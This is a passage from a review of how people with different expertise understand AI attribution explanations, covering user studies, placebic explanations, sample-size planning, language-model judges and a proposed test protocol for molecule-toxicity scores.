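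Giving the nine people more explanations did not reliably correct their mistakes. When they saw the SHAP plot next to two other kinds of explanation, several kept using their favourite for every question. One took agreement between two explanations as proof of a conclusion that neither supported. A chatbot that answered questions with a more suitable explanation did not correct the misreadings either, because it never told people why their original reading was wrong.

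The researchers then tested a remedy online with 316 people, most of whom had little knowledge of AI. Half worked with SHAP scores and half with curves that show how one applicant's prediction changes with one variable. One group saw only the explanation and a brief note about it. A second group could also ask a chatbot, which told them when the explanation could not answer their question and why. A third group had a chatbot that also showed them an explanation that could answer the question.

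Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants without using the chatbot. They could answer four from the explanation. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Help before the test | SHAP scores, answerable | SHAP scores, unanswerable | Curves, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief note only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
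| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Without a chatbot, people answered most of the answerable questions correctly but recognised fewer than three in ten of the unanswerable ones. A test with only answerable questions would have missed this larger problem. With a chatbot, accuracy rose on both kinds of question, so the chatbots did not simply teach people to choose "cannot tell" more often.

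The improvement may still be narrower than it looks. Xuan and colleagues built the chatbot's knowledge partly from the mistakes in their interviews, and the test asked about the same kinds of mistake minutes later. People with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study. The results show that readers can learn the limits of a particular explanation, but not that they would become more careful with an unfamiliar one.

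The ratings in this study cast doubt on the experiments that measured only how well people felt they understood. The full chatbot more than doubled how often people recognized unanswerable questions about SHAP scores, yet they did not rate the explanation as significantly easier to understand. People who learned only about the limits of the SHAP scores understood the scores better than people who saw just the brief note, but rated them as less detailed. The experts who complained about missing details in DashAI may likewise have understood the explanations better, but Abarca and colleagues did not test this.

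Xuan and colleagues did not compare people with different expertise, so it is unknown whether their chatbot would help a data scientist or a doctor as much. The earlier studies of data scientists suggest it might.

### What weather forecasters asked for

Weather forecasters know their field well and have to act on predictions quickly. *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service between October 2021 and May 2022. Before the interviews, the forecasters rated each of 20 possible features of a new forecasting tool as essential, useful or unnecessary.

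At least half the forecasters studied by Cains and colleagues said that both in training and in daily work it was essential to know how accurate the tool had been, how it compared with other tools, and when it failed. They also wanted to compare its output with observations, know its input variables, and explore its inputs and output themselves. Most considered it essential to examine past cases during training. The forecasters were also asked about learning which information is most important to the model, for example from attribution heatmaps, but this is not among the 13 items listed as essential to at least half of them.

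Each forecaster then read about one of two new AI tools, one that predicts the type of storm and one that predicts the chance of severe hail. Fourteen of the 16 found the tool more trustworthy when given information about its past accuracy. Even so, several said they would need to use it themselves on real storms before relying on it. One would adopt any model that performed well, even without knowing how it worked, while another distrusted black boxes on principle.

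Some of the forecasters' questions were close to what an attribution can answer. Two of the seven who read about the hail tool said a list of its inputs did not affect their trust, partly because they still did not know how sensitive the model was to each one. Another forecaster noticed that the storm tool predicted a supercell, a dangerous rotating storm, in an unexpected place, and wanted to check which inputs were responsible. But Cains and colleagues did not show anyone an attribution, so they could not find out whether one would have helped.

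Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, showed attributions to forecasters in South Korea. Through meetings with the national meteorological institute and outside experts, they identified three things forecasters need to know: how well a rainfall model performs in different types of weather, why it makes a prediction, and how confident it is. They chose attributions to explain the predictions. Integrated Gradients did best in a deletion test, so they used it to produce heatmaps over the radar images.

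Four forecasters from the Korea Meteorological Agency tried the interface. They found the heatmaps hard to understand and thought they were unlikely to use them in practice. Information about performance and confidence increased their trust somewhat, but they doubted they would use the confidence display because reading it took effort they could not spare. Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their priorities broadly agree with those of the American forecasters.

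Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps were hard to interpret because the model received only radar images, the location and the date. The heatmaps could therefore show little more than rain clouds moving sideways, while forecasters also consider how clouds grow and dissolve. In one case, high scores matched a mountain range where moist air was rising. The match made the heatmap plausible, but it is weak evidence that the model had learned the mechanism, because the model had no direct data on wind or moisture. In another case, high scores at the edge of the radar's range were probably an artefact.

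The same attributions were more useful to the developers. Kim and colleagues averaged the scores for 75 cases and found that the model mostly used data from within about 150 km. If a storm moves at up to 60 km per hour, rain more than two and a half hours away may still be outside that area. The researchers concluded that the model's forecasts for three hours ahead or more might be guesses. A forecaster could use that conclusion without seeing a heatmap.

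Much of what the two groups of forecasters wanted lies outside what an attribution can provide:

| What forecasters wanted | Why an attribution does not provide it |
|---|---|
| The tool's past accuracy, compared with other tools | The scores explain wrong predictions as readily as right ones |
| The types of weather in which it fails | The scores belong to a single prediction |
| How likely this forecast is to be right | The scores divide up the prediction without testing it |
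| Early signs of where a storm will develop | The scores show what the model used, which may not be what makes storms grow |
| Experience with the tool on past and current storms | This takes many predictions and their outcomes |

### How little research covers working scientists

Attributions can help practitioners who can immediately check the highlighted area. According to Truss and colleagues, Senoner and colleagues found that heatmaps helped people detect defects in manufactured products and read medical images. With heatmaps, inspectors' accuracy in finding faulty circuit boards rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. An inspector can look at the highlighted part of the board and see whether a component is missing. A forecaster cannot check a heatmap of a future storm this way, and a geneticist may need months of laboratory work to test a high-scoring gene.

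Truss and colleagues describe the work of Senoner and colleagues as one of the few experiments with domain experts on real tasks. Direct comparisons of user groups are also rare. In 2022, Ford and Keane wrote that there was very little hard evidence on whether people with different domain knowledge understand explanations differently, and in 2026 Abarca and colleagues still described rigorous comparisons of novices and experts as scarce.

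None of these experiments involved geneticists, chemists or climate researchers using attributions to study nature. The chemists who voted for SEAL's highlighted atoms come closest, but they judged only which picture looked right. A chemist who knows molecules well but attribution methods poorly might, like the doctors with their x-rays, trust an unfaithful attribution because it highlights a familiar fragment. Like the credit card applicants, the same chemist might also take a negative score as advice to remove the fragment. An experiment could test both predictions with a few dozen chemists, using molecules for which the model's response to each change is known.

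## How to test an explanation across user groups

An experiment with a few dozen chemists could show whether chemists understand an attribution. To show that the attribution is interpretable across user groups, researchers also have to decide what the groups should have in common. There are at least three reasonable answers:

- Equal comprehension: with the explanation, both groups answer the same share of questions correctly.
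- Equal benefit: the explanation raises both groups' scores by the same amount over no explanation.
- Same conclusion: both groups draw the same conclusion, for example about which part of a molecule to change.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose chemists and model developers answer ten questions about a model that predicts toxicity. Without an explanation, the chemists get 40% right and the developers 70%. One question asks whether the scores prove that removing a certain fragment would make the molecule safer in reality, which they do not. These are invented results for three explanations:

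| Explanation | Chemists' score | Developers' score | Chemists who wrongly say yes | Developers who wrongly say yes | Test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 85% | 15% | Equal comprehension |
| B | 60% | 90% | 60% | 20% | Equal benefit |
| C | 50% | 65% | 90% | 90% | Same conclusion |

With explanation C, nine in ten people in each group reach the same wrong conclusion, so agreement between the groups is of little use unless the conclusion is also correct. Whether an explanation helps both groups equally depends on how the benefit is measured. Explanation B adds 20 points to each group's score, but it removes a third of the chemists' errors and two thirds of the developers'.

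For most scientific uses, a minimum level of comprehension for every group is a better goal than equal comprehension, because a team can make comprehension equal by making the explanation worse for the group that understands it better. If the groups have to agree on the next experiment, they should also all reach the correct conclusion. Whether they benefit equally matters mainly to a team deciding who needs the explanation.

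### Finding experts and measuring their expertise

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) distinguishes expertise in the subject, in data analysis and in AI. A chemist with 20 years' experience, for example, may never have seen a Shapley value. Most studies that measure expertise ask participants to rate their own, which may not reflect what they know. The survey recommends reporting education, years of experience, role and qualifications as well. A short test of each kind of expertise would be better still.

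The choice of participants can change a study's result. Researchers disagree, for example, about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation over one's own judgement. Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four that did not had tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of those that did had paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake. (The review's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so these counts are approximate.)

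Few studies test explanations with the domain experts for whom the system is intended. Only 12 of the 41 papers that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed did so. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) counts 110 quantitative studies aimed at lay users and only six aimed at technical or domain experts. Studies that do recruit experts often recruit very few. According to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 21 purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found several papers that relied on two or three domain experts.

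### Questions that suit both groups

A question about functional groups is trivial for a chemist but impossible for many developers, and the reverse may be true of a question about baselines. Both kinds of question distort the comparison between user groups. If developers already score 95% without an explanation, no explanation can raise their score by more than five percentage points.

One solution is to invent a task unfamiliar to everyone. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked people to treat imaginary aliens, so that medical knowledge could not help anyone. This isolates the effect of the explanation but removes the domain knowledge that separates chemists from developers. It is more useful to ask both groups what the model would predict if a fragment of the molecule changed. Running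 the model gives the correct answer, and the condition without an explanation shows how much the chemists can guess from chemistry alone.

Questionnaires can mislead because the same statement can mean different things to different readers. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) lists the eight statements of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. One is that the explanation "shows me how accurate the machine learner is". A SHAP plot does not show this, so a developer who understands the plot should disagree, while a lay reader who misunderstands it may agree. The lay reader would then report higher satisfaction because of the misunderstanding. Another statement is that the explanation has sufficient detail, which depends on what the reader wants to do.

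Researchers validate such questionnaires. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated a ten-question scale into Italian and dropped one question because its content validity was too low. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) describes a fuller procedure, in which experts review the questions and a pilot study checks whether the answers are consistent with each other and over time. But even if a questionnaire passes all these checks, its questions can still mean different things to chemists and developers. To test for this, researchers would have to compare how answers to each question relate to the rest of the scale in each group, which takes many people from both groups.

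### Explanations that carry no information

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but gives the reader no new information. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, who found that people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. Placebic explanations provide a simple test of satisfaction ratings. If people rate an empty explanation as highly as an informative one, their ratings can't be used to distinguish the two.

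In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested explanations using chess puzzles. Online workers practised with computer-recommended moves and then solved puzzles alone. One group received no explanations. Another received placebic ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third received "actionable" ones, such as that the move uses a pawn to attack the king and a rook at once.

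In a second experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim their state pension. A placebic explanation might be that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits. The actionable version adds that the person will live long enough for the higher monthly payment to make waiting worthwhile.

| Average result in the test | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
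|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Error in pension age, in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people did significantly better after actionable explanations than after placebic ones, but their satisfaction did not differ significantly. In the pension experiment, satisfaction with the computer assistant was the same to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though this only just passed the equivalence test (p = 0.048).

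The researchers had also expected any explanation to be more satisfying than none, but neither experiment supported this. So although satisfaction failed to distinguish empty explanations from informative ones, the results do not show that empty explanations please people. Some ratings were related to performance. People who thought the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), but they gave this rating after the test, so it may partly reflect how well the test had gone.

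The evidence also has gaps. In the chess experiment, the researchers discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes. Participants' ratings of their own chess skill showed no relation to their performance, which is another reason not to rely on self-reported expertise. The explanations taught people a task rather than describing a model's prediction. Nearly all the participants in the pension experiment were novices, and Shymanski and colleagues note that experts' ratings may be more informative. Nobody has shown this for chemists reading attributions, so a study of chemists should include a placebic condition.

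### Testing on the real task

An application-grounded study tests an explanation on the job it is meant to help with. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) require a real task, real data, real users and a statistical design that isolates the effect of the explanation. They criticise a study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen levels. The study compared doctors working alone with doctors who had both a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation, so the improvement could have come entirely from the prediction.

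Amarasinghe and colleagues revisited the experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases. It reported that explanations made the analysts more accurate, but half of its purchases were fraudulent, and it counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same analysts and used the true fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%. The analysts could also pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned, instead of accuracy. They also added conditions with random and irrelevant explanations.

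With this design, the study found no evidence that adding explanations from SHAP, LIME or a third method helped analysts more than the model's score alone. The study changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most. Each condition had 500 purchases, but so few analysts took part that the results may not apply to others. For a chemistry laboratory, the equivalent of lost revenue would be the cost of making molecules that turn out to be useless.

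### Choosing what to test by simulation

Experts don't have time to test every kind of explanation on every task. Nofshin and colleagues propose testing explanations on simulated users first, then testing only the most promising explanations on people. Their simulated user is a small decision tree that learns from ten examples how to use feature scores to answer questions about a model.

The most useful property of the scores depended on the task. Faithful scores worked best for detecting whether the model had used a forbidden variable. Scores that changed little between inputs worked best for predicting the effect of changing one variable, because they captured the general trend. These scores act as slopes, so unlike SHAP values, they can be used to predict this kind of effect. When the simulated user could consider only two variables at a time, scores with many zeros worked best for predicting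 the model's output.

The simulations predicted 17 differences between explanations, and the experiment with real participants confirmed seven. No significant difference contradicted a prediction, but with a median of only ten people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed real effects. Among the top-scoring half of participants in each condition, 13 of the 17 predictions held, but this is weaker support because selecting the best scorers leaves out the people whom the explanation did not help. The analysis also excluded 131 of the 287 recruits because they failed a basic comprehension check. In a test of interpretability, those failures would be part of the result. Simulation is still a reasonable way to choose two or three designs, as long as the final test includes everyone.

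### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose scores within each group have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a team wants to detect an average benefit of $\delta$ from the explanation. With $n$ people in each condition, the standard error of the benefit is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the 5% significance level, $\delta$ must be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors, so

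$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

To detect a benefit of half a standard deviation, a study needs $n = 2 \times 7.84/0.25 = 62.7$ people per group, or 63 with the explanation and 63 without it.

To compare the benefit in two groups, the team needs four averages instead of two, one for each group with and without the explanation. If each average comes from $n$ people and scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference between the benefits is $\sigma\sqrt{4/n}$. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation therefore takes $4 \times 7.84/0.25 = 125.4$, or 126 people per average, which is about 250 experts and 250 people from the other group.

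Real differences may well be smaller. If the explanation helps chemists by half a standard deviation and developers by a quarter, the difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, and each cell needs 502 people. Xuan and colleagues planned for 53 people per condition in their chatbot experiment, which was enough for their purpose because they did not compare user groups.

To claim that two groups benefit equally, the team needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference in benefit is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Failing to find a difference is not enough. With a margin of half a standard deviation and no true difference, the test requires 138 people per cell.

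Testing each person both with and without the explanation makes the study much smaller. It removes the differences between people, and each person fills two cells. If the correlation between a person's two scores is $r$, the number of people needed per group is the number per cell multiplied by $1 - r$. With $r = 0.5$:

| Question | Experts needed, separate conditions | Experts needed, each in both conditions |
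|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation help experts by half a standard deviation? | 126 | 32 |
| Do the two groups' benefits differ by half a standard deviation? | 252 | 63 |
| Are the two groups' benefits equal to within half a standard deviation? | 276 | 69 |

The last two rows also require the same number of people from the other group. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) points out that when each person works through several conditions, the design has to allow for order effects, since people may learn from the first condition or tire by the last. The team should vary the order and use different molecules in each condition. A laboratory that can find only 32 chemists can still learn whether the explanation helps chemists, but not whether it helps them as much as it helps developers.

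### Language models as judges

Because experts are so scarce, some researchers have used language models in their place. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations for clarity, faithfulness, overall interpretability and five other qualities. The model rated each explanation from the perspective of a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user with no technical background. Its ratings were generally lowest from the end user's perspective.

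To validate the rating model's ratings, 48 people judged explanations of two models' predictions about whether one customer would leave a phone company. The main comparison paired people's average ratings with the rating model's for four explanations on eight qualities, giving 32 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.69.

This is weak evidence that the model can pick the better explanation. Much of the correlation could come from the model and the people both rating clarity high and other qualities low, whichever explanation they were judging. For single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for how well the explanation supports a decision, but with only four explanations neither figure is reliable. The comparison also averaged over all 48 people and all four roles, so it did not test whether GPT-5.4 in the role of an end user rates explanations as real end users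 do, which is what a comparison of user groups needs.

The faithfulness ratings may mostly reflect the methods' reputations. The judge could not run the model being explained, but the prompt named both the model and the attribution method, and the method alone accounted for about 87% of the variation in the ratings. For SHAP and LIME, the ratings had almost no correlation with the results of a deletion test (−0.13). Judges also disagreed on interpretability, with a correlation of −0.02 between the ratings of Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4.

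Newer language models may be better judges, but researchers would have to check their ratings against those of real readers in each group. People's ratings did not separate empty explanations from informative ones, so even a model that imitated them perfectly would have the same weakness. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend their method for large-scale screening alongside human studies. It could help a team find confusing wording before involving chemists.

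### A different text for each audience

Another shortcut is to rewrite the same attribution for each user group. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built XstrAI, a system in which one language model plans a text, another writes it, and a third reviews it. All three work from a fixed record of the SHAP scores. The system wrote separate texts for clinicians, patients and data scientists about predictions of diabetes and stroke.

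Musicco and colleagues then checked whether each text preserved the direction of every variable's score. According to a language model that extracted the directions, XstrAI's texts agreed perfectly with the scores for clinicians and data scientists, but agreement was only 0.70 for patients. A much simpler method, a single prompt that names the audience, reached 0.99 for patients. Yet language models ranked XstrAI's texts first for patients, so a team that relied on those rankings would have chosen texts that were less faithful to the scores.

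The patient texts also moved variables that a patient can change, such as body mass index, up the order by 0.6 places on average, and others, such as age, down by 0.3. Musicco and colleagues consider this a legitimate adaptation, and it is defensible if the text states that the order reflects what the patient can change. Otherwise, the patient may think that weight mattered more to the prediction than it did, or that losing weight would lower the predicted risk by the amount of the score.

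Each version therefore needs its own faithfulness check. The team can turn each text back into a list of claims about variables, directions, order and baseline, and compare the list with the scores. It should count omissions and reversals separately, because leaving out a small score may be harmless but reversing one never is. It should also look for advice or causal claims that the scores don't support.

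Giving each group a different text also makes the groups harder to compare. Five clinicians gave their texts 4.1 out of 5 for trust, and five lay people gave theirs 3.0. The gap could come from the readers, the texts or chance. To separate the effect of the readers from that of the texts, researchers could give some members of each group the text written for the other.

### A protocol for one case

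Suppose a team has trained networks to predict whether a molecule blocks hERG, a heart channel whose blockage can make a drug dangerous. The team wants to show scores that estimate how much each fragment of a molecule contributes to the prediction. The scores are for chemists, who choose which molecules to make, and developers, who look for faults in the model. The following test checks whether both groups understand the scores and notice when the ranking of fragments would change if the networks were retrained.

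1. Define the claim. Each score is a fragment's Shapley value, compared with a reference molecule in which simple groups replace the fragments. The team writes this baseline next to the scores.
2. Train 25 networks with different random seeds and different samples of the data, and average their predictions and signed scores. For each pair of fragments, count how many networks rank one above the other. Call the pair stable if at least 20 networks agree and unstable if the split is 15 to 10 or closer, and leave out the rest. If the order were a coin toss, a pair would count as stable only 0.4% of the time.
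3. Check faithfulness. Replace each fragment in turn and see how the average prediction changes. Keep the molecules for which the scores and these changes agree in direction and order, and report how many failed. Otherwise, the test could reward readers for believing something false about the model.
4. Prepare three displays: the prediction alone, the prediction with a placebic sentence ("Some fragments matter more than others"), and the prediction with the scores, the baseline and the number of networks that agree on each order. If the two groups get different wording, check each version against the scores.
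5. Write questions about which of two fragments raises the prediction more, half of them about stable pairs and half about unstable ones. Offer "the networks do not settle this" as an answer. Add questions that the scores cannot answer, such as whether a new molecule would be safe in patients, and ask which molecule to make next. Try the questions on a few people from each group, and replace any that nearly everyone gets right without the scores.
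6. Recruit 69 chemists and 69 developers, and give them short tests of chemistry, statistics and machine learning. Everyone sees all three displays, in random order and with different molecules. Before starting, record the pass mark, for example 80% correct in each group on each kind of question, and the margin within which the benefits count as equal.
7. Analyse the stable and unstable pairs separately, and compare the scores with the placebic sentence as well as with the prediction alone.

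The last step could produce results like these, which are invented:

| With the scores | Chemists | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct fragment in a stable pair | 85% | 85% |
| Choose a fragment anyway in an unstable pair | 80% | 15% |

A test with only stable pairs would have found equal comprehension. But the chemists choose a winner almost as often when the networks disagree, so they would sometimes spend weeks making a molecule because of a random seed. The team could show unstable pairs as ties and repeat the test with new chemists. If the chemists did no better with the scores than with the placebo sentence, the team should show them the prediction alone.
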